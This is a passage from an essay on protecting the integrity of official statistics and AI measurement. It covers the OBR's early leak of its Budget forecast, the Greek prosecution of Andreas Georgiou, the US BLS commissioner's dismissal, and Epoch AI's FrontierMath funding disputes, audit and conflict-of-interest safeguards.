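The bureau now blocks data from its public server before 8.30, and staff must wait for an "all clear" before discussing a release with outsiders. In June 2026 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General judged most of the fixes sufficient, but told the bureau to finish its testing procedures and make sure staff understood and followed the rules. According to Bloomberg's *audit advises change in release of jobless data* (2014), an earlier inspector general urged the Labor Department to consider ending early access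 for journalists after the department released unemployment claims figures too soon in 2012.

### The OBR's forecast on Budget day

Traders care as much about the OBR's forecasts as about official statistics. The OBR is supposed to publish its forecast when the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech, because the document contains most of the speech's announcements. On 26 November 2025, the forecast was available nearly an hour before the speech began.

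| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11.02 | The OBR emailed the forecast to its web developer. |
| 11.30–11.35 | The developer uploaded it to an area of the website that everyone involved thought was private. |
| 11.35 | Someone outside the OBR downloaded it. |
| 11.41 | Reuters reported that the Budget would raise taxes by £26.1 billion by 2029-30. |
| 11.43 | A journalist from another organization alerted the OBR. |
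| 11.52 | Senior OBR and Treasury officials discussed the breach by phone. |
| 12.07 | The developer renamed the file, after struggling with an overloaded website. |
| 12.34 | The Chancellor began her speech. |
| 13.38 | She finished, and the OBR published officially. |

The document was easy to find because its web address followed the same pattern as the previous year's, with a new month and year. Journalists at the BBC (2025) guessed it too. OBR staff knew that people might guess the address but believed that the website would block them. It didn't, because someone had switched on an option in the website's download add-on that let readers open documents in their browser. The instructions for that option included a warning that it would expose each file's real address.

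The OBR's non-executive directors investigated within days and counted 43 early downloads. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then obtained fuller records. Its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) puts the number at at least 24,701, including some partial downloads. The first count was low because a separate company stored copies of the OBR's pages around the world to cope with heavy traffic, and the OBR didn't hold that company's records. The copies also kept the document available after the developer renamed the original, and about 1,700 more requests succeeded before one o'clock.

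The records also show that people had been trying the web address since the previous afternoon. Of 534 failed attempts, 520 came from what appeared to be the same software, which at times tried every 60 to 90 seconds. The first successful download came from one of the IP addresses that software used. The NCSC found no sign of hacking or of help from inside the OBR.

The March 2025 forecast had also been downloaded early. The directors found one early download and thought it was probably harmless, but the NCSC found 16, all during the Chancellor's speech. Reuters has said publicly that it obtained the forecast early, and it sent out alerts about the contents while she was still speaking. According to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026), there is no evidence that anyone at the OBR, the Treasury or another news organization noticed. If anyone had, the OBR would have had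 eight months to fix the fault. Nobody can check earlier forecasts, because the records go back only twelve months. The OBR thinks early access before 2025 is less likely, because it used less predictable web addresses until October 2024.

The directors called the breach the worst failure in the OBR's history. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December, the day they reported. He later told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the breach was "a technical but serious error" for which he took full personal responsibility.

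A deliberate leak two weeks before the Budget proved much harder to trace. The Financial Times reported on 13 November that ministers had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. Government investigators interviewed more than 60 ministers, advisers and officials without finding the source. There is no record of what people tell journalists comparable to a web server's log, which times each request to the second. The Treasury has responded to the leak by cutting the number of officials who can see the most sensitive material and restricting how they can print or share it.

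The Treasury also considered publishing the OBR's forecast before the Budget, leaving out the effects of new measures, as the Dutch forecaster does. This would leave less to leak and let the public debate the options. It decided against the idea, arguing that early publication would feed speculation and deprive ministers of private space to decide. Speculation was intense in November 2025 anyway, and the OBR published some figures from its earlier forecast rounds to correct it. Secrecy has also made the forecast process less transparent. The OBR had published its full forecast timetable in advance since October 2022, but stopped for the spring 2026 forecast.

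### Publishing through the government's website

The OBR had apparently kept its website outside the government's network to show its independence from the Treasury, as an MP pointed out in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Its internal systems, however, had been in a separate section of the Treasury's shared network since December 2023. The OBR, a small organization with no IT department, was therefore running its website, the most exposed part of its operation, by itself.

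The NCSC recommended moving market-sensitive publications to GOV.UK, the government's main website, which can hold a document securely and publish it at a set time. The NCSC left the question of independence to the OBR. The directors had suggested, as one option, that the Treasury publish the forecasts, but only with safeguards for "real and perceived independence", Nation.Cymru reported.

In March 2026 the Treasury published the forecast at the OBR's request. An MP asked what formal safeguards protected the OBR's independence. The minister named none in his reply, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Budgets* (2026). He quoted the Treasury's own review, which said that the arrangement "should not diminish the OBR's independence" and would give the Treasury no information it didn't already have.

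The point about information is fair, since the Treasury sees several rounds of the forecast before every Budget. But the Treasury had also gained control over when the public saw the forecast, and the minister's answer didn't address that. By June the OBR (2026) was publishing on both GOV.UK and its own website as an interim measure, which makes it easier for readers to spot any delay or alteration. It plans eventually to publish directly on GOV.UK. Organizations there manage their own pages while a central team runs the servers, so the OBR could then choose when to publish, though its assessment of the government's finances would still appear on the government's website.

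## Protecting statisticians' posts and funding in Greece and the United States

Release rules protect a figure in the days and hours before publication, but a government that dislikes the figure can still dismiss, prosecute or underfund the statisticians who produce it. Greece and the United States both had laws meant to keep statisticians independent of the government. Even so, the head of the Greek statistics office spent about fifteen years fighting court cases over figures that the EU had accepted, and the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lost her job within hours of a weak jobs report.

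### Greek deficit figures before and after 2010

EU countries report their deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and EU rules limit those deficits to 3% of GDP. A government over the limit has a reason to report a lower number, and until 2010 Greece's statistical service belonged to the finance ministry. In spring 2009, Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008 and planned one of 3.7% for 2009. In October, a newly elected government revised these figures to 7.7% and 12.5%. The recession explains part of the change in the 2009 figures, which were forecasts, but the 2008 figure was a statistic for a year that had ended nine months earlier.

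Several reports, including one from the European Commission in January 2010, questioned the quality and integrity of Greek figures from this period, according to *A Statistician's View* in Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine. The association's *Open letter from the American Statistical Society on Andreas Georgiou's legal ordeal* quotes Jean-Claude Juncker, who then chaired the euro area's finance ministers, as saying, "The game is over; we need serious statistical data."

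Greece replaced the discredited service with a new authority, ELSTAT, outside the ministry. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had made his career at the International Monetary Fund, became its head in 2010 under international pressure. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). Part of the increase came from moving loss-making state companies onto the government's books, as EU accounting rules required. In November 2010 he sent the figures to Eurostat on his own authority, without a vote by ELSTAT's board, and Eurostat accepted them.

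### The cases against Georgiou

The deficit figure had political consequences because Greece was borrowing from other European governments and the IMF, which demanded spending cuts in return. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, writes that people around New Democracy, the conservative party that had governed until October 2009, believed an inflated deficit had pushed the country deeper into austerity. *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη*, an openly partisan column in the newspaper Ta Nea, argues that the right pursued Georgiou because clearing him would also have vindicated the socialist government that replaced New Democracy. To explain why a court convicted him in 2017, when the left-wing party Syriza was in power, the column alleges a backstage alliance between Syriza and the right.

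Former members of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit. A council of appeal judges cleared him three times, and the Supreme Court overturned the first two decisions. In the third, in 2019, the judges rejected a prosecutor's recommendation to try him on felony charges, according to Greek Reporter.

The case over the missing board vote lasted longer.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
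| December 2016 | Three judges unanimously acquitted Georgiou of violating his duty. |
| 2017 | A second trial ended in conviction and a suspended two-year prison sentence. |
| June 2018 | The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. |
| March 2023 | The European Court of Human Rights found that he had not had a fair trial. |
| August 2025 | The International Statistical Institute welcomed the Supreme Court's decision to reopen the case. |
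| August 2026 | The Supreme Court had annulled the conviction by about this time. |

The Greek government began a challenge to the European ruling in June 2023 but withdrew it a month later, according to Amstat News (2023). According to the Ta Nea column, the Supreme Court found in its final decision, number 922 of 2026, that the 2017 court had misinterpreted the law. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, the head of a statistical office is solely responsible for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) had cited this principle in Georgiou's defence.

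Having a board settle figures can be reasonable. The US Agriculture Department has done so since the cotton leak of 1905, using a board of career statisticians. But if board members can reject a deficit figure because they dislike its consequences, the figure is decided by negotiation instead of accounting.

Georgiou also lost a civil case over a July 2014 press release in which he defended ELSTAT's figures. He pointed out that Eurostat had repeatedly validated them, whereas outsiders had often questioned earlier ones. The official responsible for the earlier figures sued him. In 2017 a court found Georgiou liable for "simple slander", which in Greece can consist of true statements that damage someone's reputation. It ordered him to pay €10,000 plus interest and legal costs, and to publish part of the judgment. The Supreme Court annulled the decision in May 2023 and left the claim for a retrial.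 If the judgment had stood, Greek statisticians would have risked paying damages for explaining why their figures were better than the old ones.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and revised its figures for May and June sharply down. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, published by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, quotes him as saying the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". She had begun a four-year term in January 2024 after 86 senators voted to confirm her, but the law that sets the term lets a president end it early.

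Revisions like these are a normal result of publishing quickly. Each month the bureau asks more than 100,000 employers how many people are on their payrolls. It publishes a first estimate before many have answered, then revises it in each of the next two months as late returns arrive. The headline figure is the change in a large total, so a small error in the total has a big effect on the headline figure. Suppose the economy has 160 million jobs in May, and the first estimate for June is 160.15 million, a gain of 150,000. If late returns lower the June total by 0.1%, or about 160,000 jobs, the gain becomes a loss of about 10,000.

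The revisions for May and June 2025 removed 258,000 jobs, about 0.16% of all the jobs the bureau counts. Such errors can also be in the same direction for several months. For its first estimate, the bureau in effect assumes that employers who haven't answered are changing their staff numbers in much the same way as those who have. If struggling firms tend to answer late, the first estimates will be too high whenever the economy weakens, and the corrections will all be downward.

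Anyone who mistakes the first estimate for a complete count is likely to see the correction as tampering. An official who wanted to embarrass the president would probably not have begun by publishing strong figures for May and June, when he was already in office. Revisions published a year later are better evidence against tampering, because they show that large corrections don't depend on who is commissioner. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those of August 2025. McEntarfer had been gone for a year by then, and her longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, was running the bureau.

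Hours after that report, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as her successor. Trump had first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew his name when some Republicans objected. Matsumoto joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. The vote was 51 to 47, much closer than McEntarfer's, but it also covered dozens of other nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. At his hearing he promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. This is the standard method firewall, but it depends on him keeping his promise. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, said she was "much less worried" about him than about Antoni.

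### Staff losses

The bureau Matsumoto took over had lost many experienced economists and statisticians in the federal layoffs and resignations of 2025. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, by one estimate, and most of the jobs it has advertised are entry-level. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026), experts said that replacing the lost expertise would take time.

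In 2025 the bureau also collected fewer prices for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown then kept it from collecting data for October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history.

None of this proves that anyone set out to punish the bureau. Administrations of both parties had underfunded it for years, and the shutdown and layoffs affected much of the government. But a staff shortage can do the same damage whether or not anyone intends it. An office with fewer people to chase late returns will probably make larger revisions, and large revisions led to the accusation over which McEntarfer was fired.

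The administration also plans to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a new category with weaker job protection. Groshen fears the category will include statisticians, whose figures influence policy even though they don't make it. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve changes in method, but if the category includes those staff, they will be easier to dismiss.

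### Statistics as a separate branch of government

Georgiou has used his experience to argue for much stronger protection than either country had. In *Extracting Statistical Offices from Policy Making Bodies to Buttress Official Statistical Production*, he distinguishes two dangers. "Pressure risk" includes demands from outsiders and self-censorship by statisticians who guess what their superiors want. "Political attack risk" is the danger that politicians will accuse statisticians of giving in to pressure or producing bad figures. One of his examples is a politician who calls the figures "phony" and says the statisticians "cooked the books". He argues that such attacks damage the data as well as the office's reputation, because people who distrust a survey are less willing to answer it.

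Georgiou's *The production of official statistics needs to be a separate branch of government* proposes giving statistics the same standing as the courts. Judges decide each case without interference, and they belong to an institution that the government doesn't run. Most codes for statisticians protect only their decisions from interference, and Georgiou thinks this protection won't last if the government controls the statistical office's staff, budget and premises.

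Under Georgiou's plan, a law would declare the statistical office separate from the executive, the legislature and the courts, and ban it from sharing staff, administration or buildings with them. An independent committee would choose the head, who would control hiring and spending, and another committee would recommend salaries. Politicians could still decide what the office measures, but not how. The office would publish records of its meetings with politicians, so that outsiders could see whether a request for a new statistic had turned into a discussion of what it ought to show. The plan would apply to every producer of official statistics, so the Federal Reserve, for example, could no longer produce its industrial output index.

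### A budget set five years ahead

The way a government funds a statistics office can undermine this independence even if the total is generous. A government that releases funds every quarter, or has to approve each new post, can reward the office for a convenient figure within months. Georgiou's *How to fund official statistics production to support statistical principles and ethics* compares this to training a dog with small, prompt rewards. He proposes a four-part alternative.

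- The legislature approves a budget for six to eight years, which takes effect five years later. In his example, a vote in 2022 sets the budget for 2027 to 2033.
- The money goes into a trust fund, which receives fixed government transfers and a small share of an existing tax, such as 0.15% of VAT. He puts the tax income at about 0.015% of GDP, which would be €30 million a year in an economy of €200 billion.
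- A committee of the office's users decides in public how much to release each year. Its members represent parliament, the government, unions, businesses, scientists, civil society and international organizations.
- The office spends the money without further approval.

Georgiou's five-year delay assumes elections every four years. A government that voted for a generous budget in 2022 would have to face the voters before the statistics office received any of the money, so it would have little to offer in exchange for a flattering growth figure. The next budget, for the years from 2034, would come up for a vote in 2029. Statisticians might still worry about that vote, but the current budget would cover them until the end of 2033. METR's refusal of money from AI companies is a different safeguard because it limits who can put financial pressure on the group, rather than when they can do so.

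The committee is the weakest part of the plan. It decides how much money to release, so the office would still have to ask for funding every year, and the government would have a seat on the committee. Publicity and the mix of members should make it difficult to trade funding for favorable statistics, but an office that had offended several members might still receive less money.

### Objections and replies

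When critics told Georgiou that the funding plan was unrealistic, he pointed to an American institute that compares medical treatments. Its trust fund receives government transfers, which Congress fixes for ten years at a time, and a fee of less than $3 a year for each insured person. This example shows that a legislature can agree to such an arrangement, but it is weaker evidence that politicians would leave the fund alone if the institute measured their own performance.

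Others objected that "elections have consequences", and that voters should be able to change what the government measures. Georgiou agrees. Under his plan, a government hostile to climate policy could still stop the publication of greenhouse gas figures, but it would have to pass a law and take responsibility for it instead of quietly cutting the budget. The same government could also pass a law to empty the trust fund, so the plan makes interference more visible but doesn't prevent it. For accountability, he proposes published audits, parliamentary hearings and international reviews. He also argues that the harm mistrusted statistics do to markets and democracy far outweighs any benefit of keeping the office inside government, but he doesn't quantify either.

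*Does the production of official statistics need to be a separate branch*, a response to Georgiou and three other former or serving heads of statistical offices, sorts existing offices by their distance from ministers.

| Arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Linked to a ministry | France, Australia |
| Separate agency, answerable to the government | Ireland |
| Separate agency within the executive, answerable to parliament | Greece, Britain |
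| Outside the executive altogether | None known |

No country is known to have adopted the full model, so nobody can test it directly, and existing arrangements don't show that distance from ministers brings independence. Jean-Luc Tavernier and Dennis Trewin argued from French and Australian experience that statisticians can work independently inside the executive. They add that in many countries other producers, often units inside ministries, compile between 20% and 50% of official statistics. Moving them all out would be a huge upheaval, and leaving them behind would make the system harder to coordinate. They also warn that agencies outside the civil service often have less status, and that determined politicians can ignore a law.

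Greece supports the last point. Its statistical office is more separate from ministers than the French one, yet its former head, Andreas Georgiou, suffered far more. The courts that convicted him already had the separate status he wants for statisticians. But Greek politics was in crisis, and Georgiou claims only that separation makes interference less likely. His argument is stronger on funding, because the American bureau shows how much a statistical office can lose while its legal status stays the same.

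### What the law protected

In both countries the law protected the figures better than the people responsible for them. The code's rule on sole responsibility gave Georgiou grounds to send Eurostat the deficit figure without a vote, and his accusers never got it withdrawn. In America, the need for Senate approval gave Republicans who disliked Antoni a way to stop his appointment, and the bureau went on reporting job losses in some months after McEntarfer left. A president can remove a commissioner by dismissing one person, but anyone trying to falsify the figures would have to corrupt or silence many of the people who compile them and the outsiders who check them.

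Georgiou had the legal right to decide alone, but prosecutors still charged him for doing so. The Supreme Court confirmed that right almost sixteen years after he sent the figures and eleven years after he left office. In a 2021 comment quoted by the American Statistical Association, the German data scientist Katharina Schueller warned that the case would affect the incentives of Greek statisticians "now and in the long term". This effect would be hard to detect, because a statistician who decides not to make an unwelcome revision leaves no record of that decision. Georgiou lists lawyers and public relations staff among the resources a statistical office needs to withstand attacks on its reputation, and his own cases suggest that its head may need the lawyers for a decade after leaving.

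## Epoch AI: benchmarks, forecasts and paying clients

Epoch AI has neither the legal protection that Georgiou relied on in Greece nor the legal duties that came with it. It started in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models, and became an independent nonprofit with its own board in early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it had 21 full-time staff that year, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million. Most of its money comes from donors, and the rest comes from AI companies, governments and investment firms. Epoch tests models made by some of the AI companies that pay it.

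### What Epoch publishes

Epoch AI keeps databases of AI models, chips, data centres and companies. It writes benchmarks and runs models on other people's benchmarks. It also makes forecasts. Its mission statement, *Making sense of AI*, lists measuring and forecasting AI's impact as a single activity.

Epoch AI's most ambitious measurement is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and gives more credit for high scores on harder ones. The scale is arbitrary; Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

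Because a statistical model works out the difficulty of each benchmark, nobody at Epoch can rescue a failed forecast by changing the weights by hand. But staff still choose which benchmarks to include, and Epoch AI refits the whole model as new results arrive, so old scores can move. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025. Extending the trend from there to September 2026 gives

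147 + 14 × 17/12 ≈ 167,

one point above GPT-6 Astra's score. The 90% range around o3's score is about three points wide, so an ordinary refit could turn that near miss into an exact hit or a larger miss without anyone intending it.

Epoch labels its publications by type. It describes its "Data Insights", which are short analyses of one graph each, as authoritative. Its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, carries commentary by individual authors and allows "speculative forays". The label "Report" is less helpful because it covers both a study measuring how quickly the cost of AI has fallen and *AI in 2030*, which extends current trends to the end of the decade.

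The labels separate Epoch's publications, but some of the same people work on both data and forecasts. Luke Emberson, a researcher on the data team, tracks and forecasts what models can do and coordinates the Data Insights, according to Epoch AI's page *Luke Emberson*. In an Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the head of data and trends, and Jaime Sevilla, the director, predicted the next 15 years of AI. An organization this size could hardly give each job its own department. Zheng Jingping would also have approved of this overlap, since the people who forecast from Epoch's data are best placed to notice its faults.

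### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of the set. In December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25%, and the public learned at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor then complained online that mathematicians who had contributed problems knew nothing about OpenAI's connection to it.

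Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked for that permission before the benchmark was announced in November, but got it only in time for the announcement of o3.

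Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. This explains Epoch's silence towards the public but not towards the mathematicians, since Epoch says the agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla admitted that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

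A statistical office following UNECE's advice would have turned down the work unless OpenAI agreed to disclosure. Epoch did ask, but it announced the benchmark without waiting for OpenAI to agree. It had presumably spent much of the money by then, which is a good reason to settle disclosure before signing a contract.

### How much the holdout set could prove

A holdout set is meant to contain questions that a model's developer has never seen. If a model does much better on the other questions, its developer has probably prepared it for them. FrontierMath's holdout was weaker because OpenAI received the 50 problems and lacked only the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that if Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, so could OpenAI. That was possible, but Romer had no evidence that OpenAI had done it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's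 lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but declined to vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch has since published its own results for OpenAI's models, and acknowledges in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that they differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing time, and it tested them on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Romer might still reject Epoch's tests because OpenAI had seen the questions.

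The holdout is also small. Suppose a model can solve half of all the problems, whether or not OpenAI has the solutions. With 250 problems in one group and 50 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points. A gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, with 20 held out. There the gap would have to be about 29 points. Holdouts of this size could expose a model that had memorized the solutions, but not one with a modest advantage.

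### What Epoch changed

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June it added that it would own its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. The June promise came too late to cover Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark. In December 2026 OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses beside the results. Epoch also keeps the problems from other developers. It tested a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on another firm's servers "for data security".

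Epoch kept the June promise with its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a computer program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the pilot in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the benchmark, three outside mathematicians review the problems, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers. By July 2026 only OpenAI had bought access, which again gave it an advantage, but this time rivals can remove that advantage by buying access too.

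The new benchmark also has a better method firewall. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot, lists the kinds of success that would deserve a caveat, such as a solution found by brute computing power or one that relied on an overlooked earlier result. Epoch published the list before any model had solved a problem, so it can't easily invent an excuse to dismiss a result it didn't expect. Buyers must report any success to Epoch and to the mathematician who proposed the problem, but they don't have to report failures, so outsiders may not learn how many attempts a success took.

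### The 2026 audit

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags. The new version came out on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of changes.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
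| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after the audit | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Those error rates are very high for a benchmark that people had cited for a year and a half, and they cast doubt on conclusions drawn from the old scores. In October 2025 an Epoch newsletter reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and argued that less than 70% were within their reach. Part of that apparent ceiling may have come from errors in the answer key, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the key is wrong.

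When Epoch restated the scores, it gave the new version its own page and kept the old one online, marked as old. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch recalculated scores for a selection of notable models, so some older models have no corrected score for comparison. The change also mattered to prediction markets that settle on FrontierMath results.

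OpenAI appears to have paid for the audit, since Epoch lists the "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work for the company. This is awkward because removing problems can raise a model's score even if the model gets no better. For example, if a model had solved 24 of Tier 4's 48 unpublished problems (50%) and the audit removed seven it had failed, its score would rise to 24 out of 41 (59%). The stable rankings are evidence that the audit didn't favour OpenAI. But only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public, so outsiders have to take most of the corrections on trust, which would have been easier if someone else had chosen and paid the auditor.

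### Donors, clients and shares

According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Coefficient has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96% of the money from donations that Epoch lists with an amount. Epoch's clients are more varied.

| Client | Work listed |
|---|---|
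| OpenAI | FrontierMath, its audit and the verifiers for Open Problems |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations and a joint report |
| xAI | Model evaluations |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a benchmark |
| Bridgewater, Sequoia Capital | Consultations and research for investors |
| British government, EU AI Office | Consultations |

OpenAI's interest is mainly in measurement. It owns test questions that Epoch uses to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, and higher scores help it sell its models. This interest affects forecasts indirectly, through anyone who extrapolates from those scores.

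Companies that pay for an evaluation also have an interest in the result, but Epoch's work for xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is reassuring. xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and promised to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although Epoch noted that connection errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* also criticized xAI for grading another mathematics competition itself "without much transparency".

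Google DeepMind has paid for both benchmarking and forecasting work at Epoch. It funded the paper behind the Capabilities Index, and its staff helped to write it, though Epoch owns the index and has published the code. DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*, which concluded that the obstacles to continued growth in AI were probably surmountable. An AI developer has reasons to want investors and governments to believe this. The report names DeepMind as its sponsor and attributes the conclusions to its authors alone. This disclosure helps sceptical readers, but the forecast needs more protection from the sponsor's influence than the benchmark scores do, because it depends on many judgements about power, chips and data that can't be settled by publishing code.

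The main concern with investment firms is timing. Epoch has given some clients private reports and later published the data it collected for them. In May 2026 its newsletter estimated that demand for AI computing was growing much faster than supply. A fund that received such a finding two weeks early could buy chip shares before other investors, much as some traders apparently profited from officials' early access to ONS figures. Nothing suggests that this has happened. Epoch AI's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* warns clients not to base financial decisions solely on its work, which protects Epoch from clients' complaints but doesn't help investors who lacked early access.

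Coefficient Giving's interest is broader and could affect both measurements and forecasts. One of its managing directors told Epoch that Epoch's reports often supply numbers for Coefficient's analysis of when advanced AI will arrive, which guides its grants. Coefficient should therefore want accurate figures. But Epoch's staff know they depend on its support, and they could become cautious without anyone asking them to. The size of the latest grant helps, for the reason Georgiou gave when he argued for setting budgets years ahead, but Coefficient alone will still decide whether to renew it.

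Before accepting a client, Epoch asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". Sevilla's June 2025 list of such questions didn't include this one, so Epoch seems to have added it later. It is a good question, but it is only one of six that Epoch weighs, and it doesn't cover private reports. METR avoids much of the problem by refusing payment from AI companies.

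Epoch also invests part of its funds in chip and AI companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. The shares give Epoch a financial interest in both its measurements of chip sales and its forecasts of AI growth. The sums are probably too small to tempt anyone. If Epoch held $2 million of these shares and one of its reports raised their price by 1%, it would gain $20,000, less than a thousandth of Coefficient's October grant. The greater harm is to its reputation, because critics can now point to a financial motive whenever Epoch publishes an optimistic forecast.

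### Staff who leave, invest or bet

Two of Epoch's co-founders have left to start AI organizations. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which studies AI safety. In 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees founded Mechanize, which produces data for training AI to automate work. That year Epoch also released GATE, an economic model in which automation can lead to explosive growth. People about to start an automation company would benefit if investors believed such a forecast. There is no evidence that the Mechanize founders' plans influenced GATE, but a rule requiring Epoch staff to declare such plans would have let readers judge for themselves.

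Sevilla regards departures as a natural result of hiring people with different beliefs about AI, and he has a point. An organization that hired only people who would never work for an AI company would probably end up with one view of AI's future and worse forecasts. He also wrote that Epoch might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who want to make money from work they did there. Such a deal would protect Epoch's finances, but it wouldn't stop someone from designing a benchmark or choosing a research topic with a future business in mind.

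Epoch's account of its funding covers the organization's investments but has no rule on what employees may own or bet on. Transformer, a small news outlet that covers AI, has such a rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* forbids staff to own or bet on shares in companies the outlet covers, or to own AI funds, but lets them hold broad index funds. Epoch's staff arguably need a rule like this more than journalists do, because they know a new model's benchmark score before anyone else and in effect decide when the public learns it.

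### Epoch and the six firewalls

| Firewall | Epoch's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Organizational | Weak: labels separate the work, but the same people measure and forecast |
| Release | Weak: regular publication, with private reports for some clients |
| Method | Strong on openness, weaker on rules set in advance |
| Funding | Strong on disclosure, weaker on independence from any one payer |
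| Staff conduct | No published rule on investments or bets |
| Forecast evaluation | No regular published review |

Epoch's method firewall is its strongest. Epoch AI publishes its code for most of the benchmarks it runs, and readers can usually inspect a model's answers and how Epoch scored them. Dated changelogs record each revision, and they also show how much discretion Epoch still has. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text per FrontierMath problem, because more and more models were exceeding the limit. It then retested only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Two months later it found a faulty Tier 4 problem and retested only models that had scored above 10%. Both decisions saved money and probably changed little, since weaker models would rarely have benefited. But each could raise the best models' scores while leaving the others unchanged, which would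 make progress look slightly faster. An official statistician would have published a rule for such cases in advance.

Epoch most needs to improve how it evaluates its forecasts. *AI in 2030* extrapolates benchmark scores as well as spending, computing and power use, and Epoch will measure many of the results itself. Company accounts and electricity records will provide an outside check on some of them, but benchmark scores may have no such check. The 2025 impact report counts newsletters, podcast episodes and website visitors, but contains nothing like the OBR's annual review of its own errors. Epoch could still specify which results and scoring rules it will use to judge its 2030 forecasts before anyone knows which choices would make them look more accurate.

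## METR: the time horizon measure, its forecasts and its rules for staff

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do without human help. It takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access to unreleased models. It is best known for the time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The AI Futures Project and other forecasters use METR's time horizon data, so their forecasts can change when METR revises it.

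### How METR computes a time horizon

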